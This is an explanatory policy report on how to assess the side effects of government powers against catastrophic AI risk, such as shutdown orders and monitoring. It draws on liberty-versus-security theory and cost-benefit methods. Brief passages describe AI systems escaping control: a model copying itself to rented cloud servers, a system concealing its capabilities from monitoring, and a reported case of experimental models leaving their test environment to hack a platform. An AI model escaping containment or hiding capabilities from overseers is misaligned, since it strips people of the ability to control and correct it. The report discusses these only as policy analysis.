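# Assessing the side effects of government capabilities built to counter catastrophic AI risk

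## What the capabilities are and what counts as a side effect

Governments have begun to prepare for catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI) much as they prepare for epidemics and floods. They write emergency plans, give agencies new legal powers and acquire technical tools, such as pre-release tests of AI models or ways to cut a dangerous model off from the computers it runs on. Most of this effort concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and the few companies that build them. California's law, for example, treats a risk as catastrophic if an incident would kill at least 50 people, involve a chemical or biological weapon, or cause over $1 billion in losses from theft or damage, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

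The same powers and tools can hurt the people they protect. An order to shut down a model may also stop software that a hospital relies on, and a monitoring system scans the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. To choose sensibly among its options, a government has to estimate such harm in advance, usually without a past case to go by.

### Four classes of threat

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) examines which capabilities a state would need in each of about thirty imagined crises and sorts the crises into four classes.

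Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is very difficult or impossible. For example, an unreleased model might copy itself from its developer's servers to rented cloud computers and keep running there. In an AI-aided biological attack, a small group might use a model for the expert help it needs to make and spread a pathogen. In an AI-aided cyberattack, criminals might use AI agents to attack the control systems of a power grid and black out a region. The fourth class is concentration of power, in which a few people use AI to escape the usual checks on them. For example, the head of a security agency might have sole access to a model that excels at hacking and military strategy and use it against political opponents. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites those two skills in arguing that the public should know who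 has access to the strongest models.

Real incidents do not always fit one class. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had left their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Members of Congress treated this as a case of AI slipping out of control. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason magazine that by most accounts the system had simply done what its operators directed and found security holes on the way (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). A government needs a way to stop the model if the members of Congress are right, but better computer security might be enough if Thierer is.

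Official lists differ too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation of human behaviour (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). It leaves out concentration of power, which matters for any account of side effects because that is the threat a government's own new powers increase most directly.

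### Functions, targets and the moment of use

Mengesha and colleagues define a capability as a function that a government can apply to a target. For example, a government might apply the function "contain" to computing hardware, a model, the service through which people use the model, or infrastructure. The pilot's list contains 65 such pairs. Governments can plan this way without forecasting which crisis will come. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations still failed against COVID-19 because planners had not anticipated a virus that people without symptoms could spread. But a state may also build a capability for a crisis that never arrives, leaving the public with its side effects and no benefit.

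A government has a capability only if it has both the legal power and the technical means to use it. A minister may have the power to order a model's shutdown but lack the means, because officials cannot find the machines it runs on. The developer may also lack the means to shut it down. In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one supporter of a US shutdown bill pointed out that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down.

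Standing capabilities, such as monitoring, testing models and verifying what developers report about them, run all the time, even before anything has gone wrong. Triggered capabilities, such as a shutdown order, are used only once an incident is under way. Incident reporting has features of both, because the duty to report is permanent but each report follows a failure.

A standing capability does some harm every day, whether or not a threat appears, and most of the people it harms have no connection with any threat. A triggered capability does most of its direct harm in rare bursts. It also carries a risk of false activation, in which officials use it when the threat is absent or far smaller than they believe. False activation is an honest error. Officials who use the capability knowing that there is no threat are misusing it, and the safeguards against misuse differ from those against error.

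How often false activation happens will depend a good deal on how early the law lets officials step in. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists several possible triggers in the US bill, including unintended AI conduct that has caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, and an AI system that conceals its capabilities from monitoring. Officials can count deaths fairly reliably, but they have to judge whether a system is concealing its capabilities, and an innocent fault may look like concealment. Stricter triggers reduce false activations, but a government that waits for deaths will sometimes act too late.

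Standing and triggered capabilities also depend on each other. Officials can hardly target a shutdown order well unless monitoring shows them where the model is running, so the loss of privacy from monitoring is also a side effect of the shutdown power. Mengesha and colleagues tell their raters not to count a side effect again if they have already attributed it to another capability. This rule is sound for assessing the whole list, but someone assessing the shutdown power alone could then underestimate its side effects.

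### What governments hold in late 2026

Pre-release assessment in the United States is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the hacking skills of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. By its own terms, the order cannot be read to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

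The US government also has older powers that don't depend on consent. For example, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*.

Zhang and colleagues explain that China's measures of August 2023 require providers whose generative AI can sway public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

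Incident-reporting duties are further along than shutdown powers. California's statute is in force. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, it gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit but applies only from January 2027. The EU's AI Act places binding obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. They can show compliance by following the voluntary code of practice, which allows two days for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies that do not sign the code have to demonstrate equivalent compliance another way.

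California also enacted two laws in September 2026 on outside checks of AI systems, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a register of AI auditors. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives deadlines in May and December 2027 for the main steps, so neither scheme is a working capability yet.

Purpose-made shutdown powers remain proposals in the United States and Britain:

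- The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced on 23 July 2026, would oblige the largest developers to keep the means to shut their models down and would let the secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.
- California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that state officials should be able to halt a model at once on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations bind nobody and that the state has no such authority now. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.
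- In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel put forward an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. The government resisted a similar amendment in the House of Lords, with the argument that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* records that neither the Californian nor the federal proposals were law on 23 November 2026. The British bill was still open to amendment in late October. On 19 October the British government tabled a narrower change of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes this change as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and to prevent repeats.

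### What counts as a side effect

Economists use the word "externality" for a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders without compensating them, such as factory smoke drifting over neighbours' houses. Security planners use the word more broadly. For Mengesha and colleagues, it covers the cost of the government action itself, and an action with only financial and operational costs gets the lowest of their three ratings.

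The two meanings can lead to different assessments in practice. If a government closes a data centre for two days and compensates every customer in full, an economist could reasonably conclude that little or no externality remains. A planner would still record two days without the services, partly because compensation cannot undo harms such as a patient's missed operation. The losses of the AI developer that receives the order also fit the narrow definition badly, because the developer is the direct target of the regulation, not a bystander, but those losses are real and someone has to weigh them.

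The broader meaning of "side effect" therefore suits the assessment of government capabilities better. It covers any harm to people or firms from building, holding or using a capability, but not the money and effort that the state itself spends. It includes a company's bill for complying with a reporting law, for example, but not the salary of the official who reads the reports.

A capability's failure to work is a separate problem from its side effects. Thierer raises both kinds of problem with the US shutdown bill. He doubts its effectiveness because he thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also expects a side effect that could occur even if the shutdown power worked perfectly, a "false baseline of safety" in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to exceed it. Mengesha and colleagues rate effectiveness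 and externalities separately because a capability can score high on both.

Economic disruption is the most visible kind of side effect. When the US bill appeared, TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the question of how businesses would keep operating if the government switched off a model they may have built their daily work around. Loss of privacy comes mainly from standing capabilities. Chinese guidelines, for instance, recommend automated real-time monitoring of AI models' inputs and outputs, which for a chatbot are people's questions and the answers they get.

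Capabilities can also limit speech, movement and property. To pass China's pre-release assessment, a provider must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values". A procedure that could one day screen for weapons knowledge therefore already restricts political content. Containing a biological attack may involve quarantine. Closing a data centre deprives its owner of the use of the building and its machines.

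Misuse by officials is harder to foresee because it depends on who holds office later. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* said the catch in the US bill was that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. Critics could make the same objection to any administration they distrust, and such a power usually outlasts the government that created it.

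Capabilities create new security weaknesses by giving attackers new targets. If developers hand unreleased models to a government for testing, thieves have another place to steal them from. The June 2026 order sets confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements for government access, which suggests that its drafters had this risk in mind. A remote shutdown mechanism carries a similar risk, since anyone who takes it over can cause an outage.

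Some of the harm falls abroad. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that a clause in the British bill would let ministers regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with broad discretion to inspect them and test their products. A company under several such regimes could face conflicting orders, and customers in one country could lose a service because of a decision in another. CSET also warns that too much secrecy about frontier capabilities risks mistrust and misunderstanding between states.

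The last kind of side effect is the benefit of AI that people never receive because a capability delayed or discouraged it. Sources disagree even about the direction of this effect. Reason blames years of approvals and paperwork for the lack of a commercial drone industry in the United States and expects something similar from a mandatory switch. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office predicts instead that developers who can shut down their agents "will ship faster" and win customers in riskier markets. Neither offers a measurement, and forgone benefits are difficult to measure because nobody can observe a product that never appeared.

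### One power at four stages

A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area that a provider runs as a unit and rents out to many customers. Sobel's amendment, which the campaign group ControlAI has published as *Alex Sobel's amendment*, comes close to giving a government the power to shut one down. It names two possible targets, the data centre and the AI systems in it, and the choice between them largely determines the side effects. Stopping one AI system leaves the other customers running, while closing the data centre stops all of them, including those who have never used AI. Mondaq points out that an outage at a facility serving large cloud companies or banks has consequences far beyond the facility itself. But if a model has spread through the region and nobody can tell which machines it is on, closing everything may be the only option that works.

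The harm also changes with the stage that the power has reached.

| Stage | Harm | Duration | Can anyone reverse it? | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building it | The provider installs and maintains remote controls, which attackers may exploit | As long as the controls exist | The controls, yes; a break-in, often not | The provider, and customers through prices |
| Holding it | Customers pay for backup elsewhere or leave; officials can put pressure on the provider without issuing an order | Years | Slowly | Customers, the local economy, anyone whom officials pressure |
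| Using it rightly | Unrelated services stop along with the dangerous model | Hours or days | Mostly, but not a missed medical treatment | Other tenants and their users, some of them abroad |
| Using it wrongly | The same outage, with no protection in return; after misuse, damage to a chosen victim as well | Hours or days, and longer for lost trust | The outage, yes; trust only slowly | Bystanders, or the people whom officials wanted to hurt |

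To assess the side effects of rightful use, we have to compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. If the runaway model was about to disable half the services in the region anyway, only the loss of the other half and any extra time offline count as side effects of the shutdown. After a false activation, the whole outage counts as a side effect.

The rating procedure of Mengesha and colleagues mainly covers rightful use. Raters find the first moment at which a government acting in good faith would both know and agree that it should use the capability, and they judge the externalities as of that moment. This is a sensible way to make ratings comparable, but it leaves out false activation and misuse, which critics of shutdown powers fear most. A separate assessment has to estimate the effects of false activation and misuse and how often they are likely to happen.

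The columns need to stay separate for a similar reason. A one-day outage may affect a hundred thousand firms, while a leak from a monitoring system may expose the private conversations of ten thousand people for the rest of their lives. Any single score for the two contains a hidden judgement about how many lost working days equal one leaked conversation, and a reader who disagrees with that judgement cannot remove it. Reversibility matters most when officials are unsure of the threat, because they can lift a mistaken shutdown order within hours but cannot recall leaked data.

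Who bears the harm affects what a government can do about it. Mengesha and colleagues rate an externality as severe if it persists for years after the government withdraws the measure, or if it falls on people who were exposed to little of the risk, but the two call for different responses. Harm that persists for years is a reason for more caution before anyone uses the capability, whereas a government can often deal with harm to uninvolved people by choosing a narrower target or paying compensation.

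## Arguments about weighing liberty against security

People who debate protective measures often speak of a balance between liberty and security. Much of the careful writing on this balance followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and concerns terrorism, detention and wiretapping. The arguments apply fairly directly to AI, because a government that monitors chatbots or shuts down a model also imposes a loss on many people now to make an uncertain catastrophe less likely.

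### The security–liberty frontier

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule gave the idea of a trade-off its most exact form in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that governments should have wide latitude to adjust liberties in an emergency, using any legal instrument that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. They reason that every policy gives the public some security and some liberty, and that some policies are wasteful because a different policy would give more of both. Once a government has dropped all the wasteful policies, it is on the "security–liberty frontier", where any gain in security reduces liberty, and vice versa. An emergency changes the shape of the frontier. Surveillance that added almost no security last year may add a lot this year, so a sensible government tightens its policy and later relaxes it.

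Suppose a government can stop a dangerous model equally well by closing a data centre or by having the developer cancel access to that model. Closing the data centre is then below the frontier, because cancelling access would preserve more liberty without reducing security. Liberty and security trade off only when no such improvements remain.

Put this way, the thesis is hard to deny. Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, argues that critics don't contradict the thesis when they call liberty a part of security or show that many actual policies lie below the frontier, and he concludes that it should be common ground. But the thesis is compatible with nearly every state of affairs, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular measure is justified. Leonov (2017), in a doctoral dissertation on emergency government, rejects it as a test of legitimacy for a similar reason.

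The argument's practical force comes from a further assumption, that governments are already on the frontier when an emergency strikes. In the passages of their book reprinted in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), Posner and Vermeule say this is true of a "rational and well-functioning" government, meaning one that makes no systematic errors of thinking, seeks the welfare of the whole polity, and is as willing to restore liberty afterwards as it was to restrict it. The assumption looks weakest for new capabilities, because officials with little practice in shutting down AI models have had few chances to learn which methods are wasteful.

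In *Against A Crude Balance*, Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution rejects the metaphor of a balance in which rights shrink as state power grows. He also notes that opponents of security measures often disown this metaphor but keep reasoning with it. Some measures serve both liberty and security. Better protection of an AI company's servers against thieves, for example, can protect both its users' private conversations and the public. Vermeule could answer that such a measure merely moves policy up to the frontier, where more security does require less liberty. That is true, but if many real choices are like this, officials will gain more by looking for such measures than by asking how much liberty to give up.

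### Who should decide in an emergency

Posner and Vermeule's second thesis is that judges should let an emergency measure stand as long as the government has any rational basis for it. They argue that courts know less than the executive about threats and have less expertise in countering them, so there is no reason to expect courts to choose better policies. This argument can hold even if governments do badly in emergencies, as long as judges would not improve matters. A critic therefore has to show both that governments err systematically and that courts would err less.

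They consider three ways governments might systematically err. The first is panic, in which frightened officials overrate the benefits of security. They reply that fear can also overcome inertia, and that judges panic too. The second is democratic failure, in which a majority buys its own safety at a minority's expense. They think a majority could just as well demand too much liberty, and Posner and Vermeule, in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, add that courts are less able to correct such failures during emergencies than in normal times. The third is a ratchet, in which governments restrict liberty in each emergency and never fully restore it. They say that critics have no convincing mechanism for a ratchet and that there is no evidence of one in American history, a claim that can be tested against the record of past emergency powers.

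Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, had gone further, suggesting that emergency policies are often better than ordinary ones. They credit the American Civil War with the emancipation of the slaves and the Great Depression with social security, and note that countries often extend the vote during or after wars. These cases show that an emergency can break up an unjust status quo. But they provide little evidence about whether governments restrict liberty wisely, because they are mostly expansions of rights or welfare, and Posner and Vermeule do not weigh them against measures such as the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War.

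The legal scholar David Cole (2008) argues in *No Reason to Believe* that the executive is likely to give too little weight to liberty because the public relies so heavily on it for security. This seems right as far as it goes. An agency may know far more than a judge about what a model can do, but a hospital that depends on the model may know more than either about the harm that switching it off would cause.

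*Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, makes a narrower proposal that courts keep deferring to honest officials but stop when they have reason to believe that officials are lying about an emergency or have grossly exaggerated it. Judges would then tolerate a false activation of a shutdown power if it was an honest mistake, but not misuse. But they would need evidence to tell the two apart, and the agency may keep that evidence secret. Sagar (2009), in *Who Holds the Balance*, warns that the public can often address the abuse of state secrecy only after the event, and that partisanship and the executive's control of the secrets can frustrate even a late review.

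If courts are going to defer to the government once an emergency is under way, legislators have to limit a shutdown power beforehand by writing specific triggers and expiry dates into the statute.

### Whose liberty and whose security

In *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected to the image of balancing liberty against security. *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* (Meisels, 2005) explains that one of his arguments draws on the tradition of John Rawls, Ronald Dworkin and Robert Nozick, which treats rights as limits on what may be done to increase total welfare, rather than as part of that total. Dworkin called rights trumps, and Nozick treated them as constraints on the pursuit of any goal. A right against arbitrary detention exists for the occasions when detaining someone would be useful, so the fact that detention has become more useful is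 not by itself a reason to weaken the right.

Waldron also asks who loses liberty and who gains security. After 2001, the people who lost liberty were often members of a minority, while the majority gained most of the security, so it is misleading to say that "we" gave up some liberty for more security. AI monitoring could easily have the same pattern. A system that flags questions about pathogens could make everyone slightly safer but repeatedly send investigators to microbiology students, who are unlikely to become terrorists. Posner and Vermeule's ideal government would count the students' losses but give no weight to the fact that they fall on so few people. Since it maximises the welfare of its own polity, it might not count losses to foreign customers of a suspended model at all.

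Waldron's essay also includes two points about the benefits of restricting liberty for security. A stronger state is itself a danger, so people who gain protection from terrorists may lose protection from officials. The public may also want a measure because it looks like a firm response, whether or not it makes anyone safer, and Waldron thinks nobody should lose a liberty for that symbolic value.

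These arguments do not show that a state may never restrict liberty for safety, and Waldron does not conclude that. People plausibly also have a right to protection against violence, so there are rights on both sides, and calling them trumps does not settle which takes priority. Meisels goes further by appealing to the classical theory of the social contract, on which people set up a state to be safe, so safety is a precondition of liberty and there is nothing to balance. In *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, Waldron (2009) admits that the earlier essay had not explicitly addressed this possibility and takes it up using Henry Shue's theory of basic rights, the rights without which people cannot enjoy any others.

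The argument that security is a precondition for liberty shows only that liberty requires some minimum of security. People in constant fear of death cannot make much use of free speech. But it does not follow that a population already well above that minimum should give up private correspondence to lower a small risk further. The argument would be strongest for measures against an AI catastrophe that threatened the minimum itself.

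### Precaution on both sides

Many people avoid weighing liberty against security by appealing to precaution. The strictest form of the precautionary principle forbids adopting a new technology or policy until its supporters have shown it to be safe. Vermeule's *Precautionary Constitutionalism* gives a security version, the Bush administration's "one percent" doctrine, under which even a tiny risk of terrorism warranted countermeasures.

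Sunstein (2016), in *Beyond Cheneyism and Snowdenism*, argues that this reasoning is self-defeating. The title refers to Dick Cheney, the US vice president after the 2001 attacks, and Edward Snowden, who leaked documents on American surveillance in 2013. One camp insists on surveillance for fear of a terrible attack, while the other insists on limits for fear of a surveillance state. Each considers only some of the risks, and the principle would forbid both surveillance and its absence if it were applied to all of them. Sunstein concludes that governments need to manage risks, typically by weighing costs and benefits.

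Sunstein concedes that the benefits and harms of a national security measure are often hard to quantify, so he suggests break-even analysis, which means working out how likely or how large a prevented disaster would have to be to justify the measure. He also says officials should avoid needless harms, such as keeping harmless conversations for years when a week would do, and must not act on illicit grounds, such as punishing speech or prying into private lives. This last rule is not really part of cost-benefit analysis, because it excludes some benefits no matter how large they are, and to that extent Sunstein agrees with those who treat rights as constraints.

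Sunstein's last aid is maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule is hard to apply to AI, even though it seems well suited to catastrophes. Weak monitoring might at worst allow an engineered pandemic, while very strong monitoring might at worst lead to a tyranny that nobody can remove. Someone has to decide which of these is worse before using the rule. Sunstein acknowledges that maximin faces particular challenges when the goods at stake have no common measure.

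### The proportionality test

Courts in Canada, Britain and much of Europe use a proportionality test that combines weighing with fixed limits. A measure that restricts a right must pass all four stages of the test. Lord Reed set out the stages in the UK Supreme Court case *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), which concerned financial restrictions on an Iranian bank.

In a hypothetical case, a government wants developers to send every chatbot conversation to an agency, which would store it under the user's name for five years. The aim is to catch people who seek help making a pathogen.

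The court first asks whether the aim is legitimate and important enough to justify restricting a right. Preventing mass killing meets this test. The court gives no weight to finding critics of the government, because that aim fails the test, whereas an unrestricted weighing of benefits and harms would count any benefit that anyone valued.

At the second stage, suitability, the court asks whether the measure can contribute to the aim. The government does not have to show that the measure would catch every serious plotter, but it might fail if all of them could run a downloaded model at home, where the agency could not detect them.

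The third stage is necessity. Could a less intrusive measure achieve the aim about as well? Suppose that developers could scan conversations on their own computers and pass on only the suspicious ones, and that this would catch the same plotters. An analyst might put these invented yearly figures on the two options:

| | Central store | Scanning by developers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $500 million | $500 million |
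| Running costs | $20 million | $150 million |
| Loss of privacy, valued in money | $100 million | $20 million |
| Net benefit | $380 million | $330 million |

The central store passes a cost-benefit test, with a net benefit $50 million higher than that of scanning. It would probably still fail at the necessity stage, because scanning prevents as much harm with less intrusion, and saving $130 million in running costs is not normally a good enough reason to collect everyone's conversations. The court also needs less information than the analyst, because it only has to know which option intrudes more. The analyst has to put a dollar value on the lost privacy, and that value is disputed. If the loss from the central store were worth $200 million, the cost-benefit test would favour scanning too.

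This advantage shrinks when the alternative is less effective. If scanning by developers would catch only four in five plotters, the government could argue that it is not a real alternative. Lord Reed's formulation requires that the alternative not "unacceptably" compromise the aim, so a judge must decide how much lost protection is acceptable. A ruinously expensive alternative may not count either.

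In the fourth stage, proportionality in the strict sense, the court weighs the severity of the measure's effects on the people subject to it against the importance of the aim and the measure's contribution to it. This is balancing again, so much of Waldron's criticism applies. The focus on the people affected does make it harder for tiny gains to millions to outweigh a severe harm to a few. But judges have no common unit for the comparison, and two of them can reach opposite results on the same facts. Some rights are exempt from this weighing, such as the right not to be tortured, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects absolutely.

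Sunstein's ban on illicit grounds resembles the first stage of this procedure, and his rule against gratuitous costs resembles the third. Under Posner and Vermeule's "any rational basis" standard, most measures would pass after roughly the second stage.

### Surveillance against dangers that anyone could cause

Even people who believe in firm rights tend to hesitate to uphold them when the harm from doing so is large enough. Nozick left open whether rights may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses such harms to make a case for extreme surveillance.

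*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Bostrom writes that humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing forbidden acts, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as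 the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

The argument for surveillance concerns technologies as easy to use as the imagined bomb. Governments cannot withdraw materials that are everywhere. Threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die, and Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this. The state would have to stop attackers while they are still preparing, which could mean watching everybody. He sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, which is less than 1% of world output.

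That price doesn't include the harm to people the system would wrongly suspect. If one person in a million were a plotter, there would be 8,000 plotters among eight billion people. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about eight million, or a thousand for each plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people per plotter. Even that ratio would require an error rate of one in ten thousand.

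Bostrom also acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on all of life, and that people who believe everything is on the record may become guarded and conventional. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that an architecture of surveillance, once in place, is difficult to dismantle and too powerful a tool if the wrong people get hold of it. Bostrom claims only to have found one reason for stronger surveillance, to be weighed with all the others on either side, and does not conclude that states should build the Panopticon. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

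The economist Robin Hanson disputes that probability. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to small groups and warns of the downsides of relying too much on governance. Surveillance might also enlarge the group it targets if oppression turns more people against society.

Another objection, which arises at the necessity stage, is that narrower measures might be enough. Bostrom lists some against biological attack, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. He replies that these cover only some possible black balls, and perhaps only for a time. As long as building a dangerous AI system takes a large data centre, a government can watch a small number of companies and doesn't need to put cameras on everybody. The case for watching individuals gets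 stronger if a dangerous model can run on ordinary computers and its files are already in circulation.

### Building early and using late

Bostrom's most practical argument is that a surveillance system takes years to build, while the warning of a black ball might last only days or hours. A government might therefore develop the system in advance and keep it on standby until a black ball comes into view. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate the system. Part of his answer is to require permission from several independent bodies before the system can operate. He also suggests that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a crisis.

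*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes a milder version of the same idea as a general strategy for AI. Governments should avoid heavy regulation now and build up the ability to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock reason that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what its benefits and risks will be, that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that competent institutions take years to build. They want reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security at AI companies, and more experts in government. Some of these measures would require little work from companies. They estimate that a reporting rule the US government proposed and later abandoned would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

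Some people would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a given measure, because the remaining 5% could matter so much. This reasoning works for public money but doesn't automatically apply to side effects. A useless reporting duty wastes a little of a company's time, while an unused store of private conversations remains a target for thieves for as long as it exists.

Winter and Bullock take up the objection that regulators who are equipped to intervene will see more reasons to do so. They admit that they cannot rule out abuse, but they think it is short-sighted to prevent overregulation by keeping regulators incapable. They also expect a better-informed government to act less heavy-handedly in an emergency. Both sides could be right, because preparation may make interventions more frequent but each one less harmful. If an unprepared government would intervene once in a decade and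 do $10 billion of damage, while a prepared one would do $2 billion each time, preparation reduces the total damage as long as the prepared government intervenes fewer than five times in that decade.

Deliberate misuse is a harder problem because a government's skill does not reduce the harm. Winter and Bullock therefore leave wider emergency powers off their list. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. In their view, the government appears to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. They add that one might want the executive to be able to do the same things in a real emergency. So they prefer capabilities that help a government protect its citizens without equally helping it to threaten them. Testing models for dangerous skills fits that description fairly well, unlike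 a standby system for watching everyone or a switch that can turn off any company's model.

In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that advanced AI could produce either a despotic state, through surveillance and control, or a state that loses its legitimacy to private actors with stronger AI. A government that builds no capabilities of its own avoids only the first danger. Winter and Bullock rely on elected bodies to oversee the capabilities they recommend, which in the United States means Congress and the White House. White House oversight is little protection if the president misuses the capability. Winter and Bullock also suggest a law under which officials could use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders, but somebody other than the president would have to be able to enforce it.

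## Cost-benefit calculations for security measures

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, who directs a research centre on infrastructure reliability, have spent years supplying the numbers that Sunstein's break-even test needs for American counterterrorism. Analysts face much the same problem with terrorism and AI catastrophes. The worst events are rare, they could cause enormous losses, and nobody can count the ones that a measure prevented.

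### Four inputs and a break-even probability

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, calculate the yearly benefit of a security measure by multiplying three quantities:

- p, the chance of a successful attack in a year if the measure did not exist
- L, the loss from a successful attack
- R, the share of the risk that the measure removes, by making an attack either less likely or less damaging

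The fourth input is C, the yearly cost of the measure. The measure is worth having if p × L × R is greater than C. Dividing both sides by L × R gives the break-even probability:

p* = C ÷ (L × R)

Suppose a barrier costs a city $1 million a year and would halve the $200 million in damage from a truck attack. The break-even probability, p*, is 1 ÷ (200 × 0.5), or 1% a year, so the city only needs to judge whether the chance of an attack is above or below 1%. If p* is above 1, it is easier to read as the number of attacks that would have to happen each year for the measure to break even.

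According to Mueller and Stewart, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) often scored possible targets by adding up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences to up to 20 points for the likelihood of an attack. A target that nobody would ever attack could therefore score 80 out of 100, whereas multiplying by the likelihood would give it a score of zero. DHS also tended to rank targets without estimating how large any of the risks was. Such a ranking can help divide up a budget but can't show whether the money should be spent at all.

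### What the method implies for American counterterrorism

By 2009, governments in the United States were spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Mueller and Stewart get this figure by adding $50 billion for federal agencies, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for states and cities. They assume that the older security measures and a more watchful public already removed half of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45%, a figure they chose to be generous to the government.

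| Loss from one attack | Example | Attacks needed to justify $75 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | A small car bomb | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings of 2005 (upper estimate) | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | 11 September 2001 | About 1 a year |
| $1 trillion | Nuclear bomb at a port | 1 in 6 years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb in central New York | 1 in 30 years |

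Mueller and Stewart (2011) conclude that the increase in counterterrorism spending was excessive. This doesn't depend much on the assumed 45% risk reduction, because even if the new spending had removed all of the risk, it would have been justified only if 750 small attacks a year would otherwise have occurred. The assumed loss per attack matters more. In 2011 they treated $100 million as a high estimate for an attack like the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014), they put the same attack at about $500 million, after the Boston Marathon bombing had shown how much a city loses when businesses close and visitors stay away. With that loss and a risk reduction of 50%, the threshold falls to 300 attacks a year. That is still almost one a day, so the conclusion holds even with a loss five times as large.

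Some security measures may pass a cost-benefit test. The FBI was spending about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If this removed 90% of the risk, it would pay for itself by dealing with six or seven attacks a year the size of the Boston Marathon bombing, or one on the scale of September 11 every 60 years. Mueller and Stewart acknowledge that some people might find the September 11 figure plausible enough to justify the spending.

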